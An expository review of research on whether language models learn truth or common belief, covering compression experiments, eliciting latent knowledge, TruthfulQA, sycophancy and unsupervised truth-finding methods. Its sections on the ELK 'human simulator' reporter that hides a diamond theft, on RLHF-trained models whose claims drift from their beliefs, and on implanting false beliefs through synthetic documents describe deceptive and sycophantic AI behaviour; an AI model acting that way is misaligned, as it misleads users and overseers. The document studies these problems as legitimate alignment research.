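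They tested the idea on artificial text. Each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, a model that can tell which kind of example it is reading saves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

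bits on the second attribute. That is 1 bit if half of the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The team then worked out how a transformer with a single layer detects a false statement. By the time the network reaches the second subject, it has added up contributions from the earlier tokens. "France" contributes a vector for its stored answer, Paris, minus a vector for France. "Paris" contributes a vector for France minus one for Paris, so the two contributions cancel if the text gives Paris as the capital of France. If the text gives Rome instead, the second token contributes a vector for Italy minus one for Rome, and nothing cancels. If all four vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true statement and 4 for the false one.

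Layer normalisation, a standard operation, then rescales the network's whole vector to a fixed length. After a false statement, the leftover vectors take up much of that length, so the network's prediction for the second attribute shrinks. Paris also remains as strong a candidate as the right answer to the second question. After a true statement, little is left over, and the network predicts the right answer confidently. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this design, a flat boundary separates true from false with the normalisation but not without it.

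When they trained all the weights of such a network, with 99% of the examples true, it first memorised the correct attributes. This took fewer than 1,000 batches, and by then it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false examples. The boundary between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the probability of the correct attribute in false examples dropped at about the same time. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

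Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, behaves as the hypothesis predicts. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a factual statement fell by a factor of about 4.6 when the statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to raise that probability again. Representing which statements are true can therefore help a model compress text without making it favour true statements, because the shortest code after a false statement comes from predicting another falsehood.

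The direct evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain or not. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were marked false, and two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. But "false" here means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so an accurate report that two governments did not hold talks would contain a false event. The figures therefore show that such non-events cluster, not that untrue claims do.

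"Truth" in the artificial text also means the attribute that appears most often with a subject, and the errors are random. If nearly all the examples paired France with Rome, the network would store Rome and treat Paris as the error. The mechanism explains how a model can separate a common answer from scattered exceptions. It gives no reason to expect that a model can separate the truth from a false system that is equally common and orderly.

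The boundary works better for some kinds of falsehood than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers trained to separate true from false in one domain worked in most others but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. The additional training that turns a model into a chatbot moved its representation of these lies even further from that of other falsehoods.

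### A corpus with two answers to every problem

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth over an equally common falsehood. His main corpora each contain 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice in the same format, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so neither frequency nor style favours the truth. He trained small transformers of 3.5 million to 86 million weights from scratch on this text.

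The corpora differ in the kind of mistake they contain. One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In the corpus with random errors, a step goes wrong in an unpredictable way, and the answer might be 2x + 11. In the corpus with coherent errors, the same false rule is applied to every problem of a given type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c changes the answer to 2x + 5.

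Under MDL, a consistent false rule takes about as few bits to encode as the true one, while random errors take many more. Krestnikov therefore predicted that the networks would favour correct solutions over random errors but would not prefer the true rule to a consistent false one.

Researchers usually measure a model's preference for correct solutions by pair accuracy, which is how often the model gives the correct solution to a problem a higher probability than a wrong one. This measure is misleading when a mistake can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which of ten possible mistakes will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct solution wins every comparison, even though the wrong solutions together are just as probable.

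In Krestnikov's main corpora, each problem appears with only one wrong solution, and a network would give that solution the full 50% probability if it had memorised it. Otherwise, the network splits the 50% among all the mistakes it assigns any probability, so pair accuracy is still too high.

To avoid this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and added up their probabilities. His measure is

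share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct solution a share of exactly 50%, however it divides the other half among the wrong solutions. A share above 50% means the model favours the correct solution beyond its frequency in that text.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The table gives the results in percent, averaged over four training runs. The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length.

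| Weights | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | Coherent errors: share | Coherent errors: share at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 |

A model with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution when the alternatives contained random errors. This was 9 points above the frequency of correct solutions in the text, while pair accuracy was 37 points above chance. With a second corpus, built by a different generator, the probability was 59.4% at the same model size.

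The smaller networks could have had a weak preference for the truth despite their low shares. Small networks give some probability to solutions that never appear in training, and the measure counts these as false. When Krestnikov trained networks on a related corpus with only correct solutions, the share was 99.7% with 86 million weights but 64.1% with 3.5 million.

Networks trained on coherent errors showed no preference for the truth at any size. Their shares of 43.5% to 48.8% may reflect length rather than a preference for the false rule, since the wrong solutions were on average about half a character shorter and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

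Even the 59.0% is hard to attribute to compression. The shortest code for a corpus comes from matching its frequencies, so an ideal compressor of this text would have a share of 50% whether the errors were random or coherent. A network that gave every correct solution a probability of 59% and the wrong ones 41% would use about 0.02 bits more per solution than one that gave them 50% each. The difference is small, but it means the preference must come from how these networks learn, perhaps because a rule is easier for them to learn than thousands of separate mistakes. Training them until they matched the text's frequencies exactly would remove the preference.

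When one answer was more common, the network's preference depended heavily on whether the errors were coherent or random. When coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the smallest network preferred the false system in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one possible wrong solution. Random errors had to be far more common to have a similar effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give correct solutions a 20% share, but the network with 86 million weights gave them 36.1%, or 31.4% for solutions of equal length.

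Krestnikov also had the networks write solutions, choosing the most probable character at each step. The largest network solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on coherent ones. Random errors can help here even without any preference for truth, because the false half of the training text is split among many different errors. This split makes pair accuracy a bad measure of preference, but it helps a user who takes only the most likely answer, unless the sources all make the same mistake.

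The result for coherent errors also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false copies using one fixed set of substitutions, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on an equal mix of the two preferred the true version of new paragraphs 45.9% to 48.7% of the time. He could not run a fair test with random substitutions, because a paragraph with eight names has too many false versions to list. The false paragraphs were also about 28 characters longer than the true ones, and he had too few pairs of equal length to correct for this.

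### Errors that follow a learnable pattern

Krestnikov also tried errors that fall between a coherent rule and random errors. In these corpora, a wrong product is the true product plus a number from a fixed table of ten. In the simplest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines which entry to add, so a network can learn to predict the mistake. In harder versions, the choice depends on the sum of two or three last digits. In another version, it depends on all the numbers in the problem, and no network learned to predict the mistake.

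For these tests he trained larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, and used new problems of the same kinds. The table shows the percentage shares for solutions of equal length. In every row except the coherent one, the correct solution competes with the same set of about 17 or 18 wrong ones.

| How the corpus chooses the wrong solution | 474 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
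|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| By all the numbers in the problem (not learned) | 54.8 | 54.6 |
| By three digits | 48.8 | not tested |
| By two digits | 49.2 | not tested |
| By one digit | 43.4 | 43.7 |
| By a single coherent rule | 49.9 | 49.3 |

Making the choice of error predictable therefore lowered the correct solution's share by about 11 points. The networks still gave the correct solution almost twice the probability of the wrong one that the rule selected. The share fell below 50% because they also gave probability to wrong solutions that the rule had not selected. The networks may have shifted towards the false system, or they may only have become less sure of the arithmetic. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the networks, so he can't tell which.

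### What Krestnikov withdrew

In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, Krestnikov made a stronger claim. He claimed that a network prefers correct answers more strongly when the errors are less compressible, meaning that the false system takes more bits to describe. He withdraws this claim in the current version because both experiments he built to support it turned out to measure something else.

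One experiment used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. With two rules, recording which one applies takes an extra bit per problem, so the false system has a longer description. Pair accuracy in the smallest network rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the share of true answers was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had only split the false half of the training data among more rules.

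The other experiment kept a single false rule and made it longer. The wrong product was the true one plus a number from a repeating list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with only the wrong one in the corpus, the correct solution's share in the largest network rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the list grew. When he counted every wrong solution the list could produce, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, in order of list length. The networks had not fully learned the longer lists, so they spread their probability over the entries, which raised the correct solution's share in the narrower comparison.

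He also withdrew two smaller claims: that networks reject the truth in favour of a coherent falsehood, a result that was an effect of length, and that they prefer truth over random errors at every size. He still interprets the results in terms of compression, but no longer claims to have measured it as a cause. Errors that a network can learn to predict also take less space to store, so the results for learnable patterns fit the compression account but do not confirm it.

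OpenTrain, a site that collects research papers, still carries the withdrawn claims. It pairs the paper's current title with an old abstract, in which Krestnikov claims that pair accuracy rises from 65% to 85% with model size and that the preference "tracks the compressibility structure of errors".

One result doesn't fit the claim that networks never filter out a coherent falsehood. When the list had a single entry, the false rule added the same number to a product every time, like the multiplication table in which every product is one too high. This is as coherent as a false rule can be, and the solutions were equally long, yet the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the largest network and 62.6% in the smallest. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, but he notes that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct. The false rule may also have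 been harder for the networks because it requires calculating the true product and then adding to it, which would fit the smaller effect in larger networks.

The preference for truth over random errors is also less secure than a single figure suggests. In the main corpora it appeared only in networks with 86 million weights, but in the second corpus it appeared in networks with 12 million or more. In the tests on new problems it was clear only in networks with at least 418 million weights, which were based on the newer Qwen3 design. A network of almost the same size as the smallest of these, but with the older GPT-2 design, showed it only marginally. The networks with more than a billion weights saw less than half of their training text, and Krestnikov trained only two for each condition. He also didn't test a false rule against random errors in a corpus that leaves out the truth, which would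 show whether being true adds anything to being consistent.

### Falsehoods that conflict with other knowledge

Kelly's argument depends on links between subjects, and Krestnikov's main corpora have few of them. A false rule for expanding brackets, for example, never has to agree with anything outside the problem. In one further test, Krestnikov added checks from other kinds of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors. The smallest network then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 47.2% without the checks. The largest network did so in 60.5% of pairs with the checks and 51.4% without them. This is what one would expect if true claims have an advantage when they must fit with other truths. However, he measured only pair accuracy, which had already given him misleading results elsewhere.

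No independent group seems to have repeated Krestnikov's experiments on a large model, but others have trained large models on false documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) described in detail a world in which a false claim was true, for example that cakes should be baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. They had a language model generate 40,000 varied documents consistent with that world, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

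The falsehood usually affected the model's outputs well beyond the question it answered. For example, the model used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and the false claim affected its estimates of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The model mostly kept to its false claims through four rounds of argument with another model. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false, and that it should rely on common sense, had only a slight effect. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference.

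Claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This supports a limited version of Kelly's argument, that a falsehood is hard to establish when it conflicts with much of what a model has learned. A wrong baking temperature or an invented sports story conflicts with very little. The test also favoured the falsehoods more than Krestnikov's did, because the documents supporting them did not compete with an equal number of correct ones.

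Short, isolated falsehoods seem to have a shallower effect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models, the largest with 48 billion weights, on a thousand statements per country such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then asked the models yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of four cities, and used a fixed procedure to pick one city out of eight from the answers. This procedure picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on matching true statements. The models had learned to complete the sentence with the false capital, but their other knowledge of capitals still shaped most of their answers.

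The contrast with the baking temperature suggests that models absorb a falsehood more deeply when the training text also contains its consequences. This evidence is tentative because the two teams used different models, training methods and tests. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar within a single experiment, in which they trained models on Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The models mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. They often left out the inflated number, so they repeated the story more reliably than the arbitrary figure attached to it.

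Models do not steadily get better at telling truth from falsehood as their compression improves during training, either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of the OLMo 3 models, which have up to 32 billion weights, saved at different points in training. They gave each copy examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or the reverse. Performance repeatedly collapsed and recovered during training, although the training loss showed nothing unusual. Wen and colleagues think that general and superficial ways of predicting text compete for space in the network, and that the most recent training data may determine which dominates.

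## Whether the simplest way to answer reports facts or common beliefs

Krestnikov's networks were trained on a true answer to every problem alongside the false one. Some misconceptions are contradicted much less often, because most people who write about the subject share them. A model trained on human answers can fit them by learning what is true or by learning what people would say. Both methods give the same answers wherever people are right, so correct training answers fit both equally well. If a preference for short descriptions decides between them, the model will learn whichever is simpler to describe.

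### Translating knowledge or simulating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary security system to study the problem. An AI controls the equipment in a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, works out the results of a series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The owners can't follow the actions in a plan, so they judge it by the predicted video. If a plan let a robber put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one, the video would look fine.

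To predict that video, the predictor has to take the picture and the theft into account. The owners therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on situations that they understand themselves. Two very different reporters would answer all of those training questions correctly:

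- The direct translator finds whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state and puts it into words.
- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

When the picture hides the theft, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

In MDL terms, the two reporters have the same L(D|H) if the training answers are all correct, so the choice between them depends on L(H), the length of the reporter itself. Predictable mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator. Suppose people answer a million yes-or-no questions and get 1,000 wrong, in ways that a good model of human error could predict. The translator would need a list of those exceptions, about 11,400 bits long, while the simulator would reproduce the mistakes without one. The simulator could therefore be thousands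 of bits longer than the translator and still have the shorter total description length.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems. If an evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that does as well as possible under that evaluator's feedback is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator. The second theorem assumes that the training method does not favor any one model over others that perform equally well. A simplicity preference violates this assumption, so the theorem leaves open whether such a preference would help.

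### Which reporter is shorter

The translator seems simpler at first, because it needs only a dictionary that matches human concepts to parts of the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. A penalty on complexity might therefore be enough to produce an honest reporter.

Christiano and colleagues object that the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the dictionary can keep growing. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator has to define "diamond" and "person" in terms of atoms. These definitions get longer with each layer between the predictor's concepts and ours, and could eventually take more bits than the model of human reasoning. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question shortens the dictionary, but if the predictor is large enough, the simulator would still be shorter than the translator.

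They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain what they see with seven kinds of object, one of which "moves diagonally". The predictor tracks every cell, so a translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object. As the objects get larger, these patterns grow in proportion to their number of cells, but the rules that people use for the objects' behaviour grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator could have the shorter description.

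Any good predictor of human text must already contain a model of people, which gives the simulator a further advantage. The simulator can reuse that model, as Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) points out, while the translator may need new machinery. If, for example, it takes 1,000 bits to point to the right part of the existing model and 10,000 bits to specify a translator, a simplicity preference would favor the simulator by 9,000 bits.

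Christiano replies that the longer option stores the same information twice. The translator specifies how to use language, and so does the predictor's model of people, who speak that language. A better code would specify the translator first and then accept only models of people who use words in the same way on the training questions. If just one in 2^10,000 possible models of people passes this test, specifying the people takes 10,000 fewer bits. A system with both reporters would need 11,000 bits for them but 10,000 fewer for the people, a net addition of 1,000 bits, the same as the simulator alone. This argument therefore produces a tie at best. The translator would need some other advantage to be preferred, such as training questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers the developers have checked carefully.

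In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which came out of work with Christiano, Evan Hubinger looks for ways this could fail. Hubinger thinks the translator could very plausibly reuse the predictor's information about language even under an ordinary simplicity preference, which would remove the simulator's advantage. But that reuse might not work if the predictor represents people as networks of neurons, because the information would be hard to extract. If the predictor instead contains a model of people's reasoning, including their biases, the simplest translator might copy the biases too and give the same answers as the simulator.

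Christiano's two-reporter code has its own weakness, because a learner can make the reporters agree by changing its model of people. For example, predicting what people would do if they lived for a million years may be complicated. A model in which nobody ever chooses to live that long doesn't have to make that prediction, so it takes fewer bits. It still fits all the training data, but it is wrong about people.

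### Other proposals that use compression

Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding reporters that fit only one predictor. A translator depends on the details of its predictor, so knowing the translator narrows down what the predictor could be and shortens the predictor's description. A simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with many predictors and narrows them down much less. However, a simulator could also be made to fit only one predictor if it stored a description of that predictor and gave nonsense answers when attached to any other. Storing the description would add few bits if it were short, as it might be for a predictor that simulates a vast number of atoms under a few simple laws.

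Another proposal shortens the translator by leaving most of it out. The reporter would specify that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, rather than define them in terms of quarks. A search would then look for something in the predictor that matches everything people believe about diamonds. A few facts might be enough to identify the right concept, while a simulator would have to include all the others. But the search could also find a simulator, because its answers match people's beliefs too. The short specification would have to rule out simulators, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether any specification can.

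The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal from its early 2022 contest to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. The compressed state would contain enough to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video, which a simulator would need. The counterexample is a compressor that itself simulates the person. It would work out which answers a person would consider likely and store only those, in the shortest possible code. Because this discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, it takes fewer bits than any code a translator could use, though it may require too much computation to be practical. The Alignment Research Center expects that a real compressor would translate in some places and imitate people in others.

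A penalty on computing time is somewhat more promising. A simulator has to work through its model of a person to answer a question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But if the training questions need only easy inferences, the simulator's work stays fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to search through more and more of it. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of training questions is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

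Christiano and colleagues also suggest checking a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose that some harmless-looking action makes tampering with the camera far more likely, and people don't realise this. The diamond then looks safe in half the cases where the action occurs, nearly always because of tampering. A simulator that treated tampering and real security as equally likely would report each in 25% of cases but both together in only 0.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time, so the answers would look suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to pass any check a person can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth.

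These counterexamples are all worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can think of one plausible predictor that would defeat it, so their arguments don't show that simulators are usually shorter. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. But the counterexamples do show that nobody can assume the shortest reporter is honest without knowing how the predictor represents the world.

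### Common misconceptions and larger models

Language models first learn to predict the next word that a person wrote, so this stage of training directly rewards simulation. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested the consequences with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58%, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. They were better at predicting human text, which includes the misconceptions.

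That trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported in January 2025 that scores now seem to improve with size even in base models. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chat model, therefore can't be the whole reason for the reversal. It does explain much of the chat models' lead, since they still score substantially higher than base models of similar general ability. Some of post-training's effect may be specific to the benchmark, because developers may have aimed for good results on TruthfulQA or similar questions.

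Post-training hasn't always produced high scores. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 67.0% for Qwen2-72B Instruct and 51.6% for the chat version of Gemma 2 27B. Both are older open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers like those human raters prefer. The survey suggests that raters often value helpfulness and smooth conversation above careful fact-checking, and that models therefore learn to confirm users' misconceptions.

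The multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A version released in response has only two options per question, partly to stop models from picking the odd one out. But *Judging by the cover* reports that a classifier using six features of the wording, such as the number of negations, gets 68.9% on this version, again without seeing the questions. That is higher than 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. A model with a score in the sixties may therefore have learned how true answers tend to be phrased.

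A perfect score on TruthfulQA would not show that a model is a translator rather than a simulator. People wrote the answer key, so a model that simulated a well-informed person would also get every question right. TruthfulQA can distinguish a simulator of the average writer from a simulator of an expert, but it doesn't cover the vault problem, which concerns facts that no human evaluator knows.

### Inferring what kind of author is writing

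Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn to recognise kinds of author, which they call personas. Some groups of writers are generally truthful and others are not, and members of each group share other features, such as style or the sources they cite. Inferring the kind of author therefore helps a model predict the rest of a text. The clustering of true and false statements helped prediction in a similar way in the work of Ravfogel and colleagues, but here the model infers a property of the writer.

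Joshi and colleagues supported the idea with two observations. A classifier that reads a model's activations can predict, before the model starts to answer, whether the answer will be truthful. Training a model on true answers about some topics also makes it more truthful about others. In an experiment with artificial arithmetic text by several imaginary authors, a model learned a general truthful persona only if the truthful authors shared something besides being right.

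The persona hypothesis would explain how a modest amount of post-training can improve answers on many subjects. The model can switch to predicting a more reliable kind of author instead of relearning each fact. The hypothesis may also help explain why larger base models improved, if they are better at recognising that a trick question about a myth is likely to come from someone who knows the right answer. But a model that simulates careful authors will also repeat their shared mistakes, and the hypothesis gives no reason for the model to prefer them to an equally common group that follows a consistent false rule, like the ones in Krestnikov's corpora.

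### Training with flawed feedback

Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers give some support to the hope that training will find the honest reporter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. The strong model often ends up more accurate than its teacher, although it never sees the correct answers. It does better still if it first trains on unlabelled text related to the task. One explanation is that the strong model already represents the right concept, so learning the concept is simpler than learning the teacher's scattered mistakes. But the strong model also copies some of the mistakes, and Harris and colleagues argue that it is more likely to copy systematic ones. For example, "agree with the user" is a very short rule that can fit a lot of flawed feedback.

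*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured an effect of such feedback by comparing what a model had observed (good news, bad news or nothing conclusive) with what it then claimed. The association between the two, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after it. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that its beliefs had changed much less than its claims. It still had the information that a translator would report, but training for user satisfaction had weakened the link between that information and its claims.

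Harris and colleagues come closer to testing which way of answering a model learns in training. They gave Qwen2.5-7B one-digit addition problems and asked it to judge whether a user's proposed answers were right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for noticing and s points for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values in that range are equally likely, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the reward gives a model that isn't told s no reason to prefer honesty to agreement. The model wrongly agreed in 47.4% of cases before this training and in 47.9% after it. In this test, any preference for simplicity in the training was not enough to make the model honest.

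The team then trained the model on prompts that each described the evaluator's suggestibility, and tested it on prompts describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description absent from training. Wrongful agreement fell to 21.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs still produced a sycophantic model. Adding the descriptions also changed the feedback, which rewarded honesty more than agreement whenever the prompt showed that s was below 1.

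A second experiment used the same method on political bias. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 82.0% for the original model. The labels therefore prevented a little under half of the drop in even-handedness.

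These results suggest that a model can learn how an evaluator's weaknesses affect the feedback and then answer as a better evaluator would want. They don't distinguish a translator from a simulator of that better evaluator, because anyone can check a one-digit sum, so both would give the correct answer.

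## Whether answers that predict one another are true

The training methods in the previous section depended on evaluators, who make mistakes. Another approach uses no evaluators and looks for the set of answers with the shortest code under the pretrained model's own probabilities. The hope is that true answers help predict one another, so a set of them takes fewer bits than a set that mixes truths and errors. But a coherent set of false answers also takes few bits, so whether this approach finds the truth depends largely on which consistent set the model can encode in the fewest bits.

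### Consistency between yes and no

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried a simpler version of the idea that uses only the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It records the model's activations for both versions and subtracts the average of each group, which removes most of the difference due to the words "yes" and "no" themselves. It then looks for a direction in the space of activations that gives each version a probability of being true. The search minimises the average of

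(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ is the probability that the "yes" version is true and p₂ the probability that the "no" version is. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. Giving every statement a probability of 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, which included factual questions and reviews to classify as positive or negative. Asking the same models directly gave 67.2%, and a classifier trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put wrongly answered questions before each new one. With these prompts, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

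However, reversing every answer in a consistent set doesn't change its loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group treated as the true one and reported the higher result. Any other feature that differs between the two versions of each question would satisfy the loss as well as truth does.

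### How internal coherence maximization works

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also measure how well the answers to different questions fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a list of claims as true or false and scores the whole list:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | its claim, all other labelled claims)) − contradictions

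The first part, the sum, is the mutual predictability of the labels. For each claim, the model assigns a probability to its label, with all the other labelled claims in the prompt. The sum therefore favours labels that take few bits to encode once the rest are known. The second part counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same arithmetic problem. Without it, labelling every claim "true" could be the most predictable choice. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

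Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two make the same comparison between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label the four claims, but only four mark exactly one claim in each pair as true. Two of these four favour honest conduct in one pair and dishonest conduct in the other, so neither pair's labels help to predict the other's. The last two are opposites, one always favouring honest conduct and the other always favouring dishonest conduct. The pretrained model has learned what "harmless" means, so it gives the honest labelling a higher probability, which is how the method identifies the true group of claims.

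A list of a thousand claims has far too many possible labellings to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

1. It labels a few claims (usually eight) at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds likelier in view of all the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two claims and chooses the one with the best score.
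4. It keeps the change if the total score has gone up. If the score has gone down, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

The search then repeats steps 2 to 4. With the published settings, it has a 90% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 1 at the start, and about a 46% chance after a thousand steps. Accepting some of these changes helps the search escape labellings that no single change would improve. Repairing contradictions before comparing scores has a similar purpose, because a correct label might conflict with several wrong ones and would be rejected if those stayed unchanged. The search needed between two and four steps per claim on average.

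### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train pretrained Llama 3.1 models and tested them on new claims. The three tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, to judge answers to TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, and to say which of two chatbot responses from the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless. The table shows accuracy in percent.

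| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 48 | 60 | 50 |
| CCS | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |
| Training on labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| Training on labels from ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Training on benchmark labels (Alpaca: human labels) | 78.1 | 92.0 | 65.5 |

The labels from ICM were nearly as useful as the benchmarks' own labels, and on Alpaca they were more useful than labels from individual human annotators. In a fourth task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Its accuracy was 79.7% with ICM and 80.5% with the correct labels, compared with about 60% for people.

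Wen and colleagues also took correct labels and changed some at random until they were only as accurate as the method's. Models given these labels did substantially worse than models given the method's. The method's mistakes therefore seem to do less harm than random ones, perhaps because they are consistent with how the model already represents the task.

TruthfulQA matters most here, because labels that followed what most people believe could also be predictable. The search mostly separated truths from myths instead. But *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the answer key had leaked into this test. Whenever the benchmark gave two answers to the same question the same label, the rule against contradictions required the search to do so too. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its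 national government, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The search had to call all four true or all four false, so a model that could rule out London also got the other three right. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found only moderately lower accuracy on TruthfulQA without the rule.

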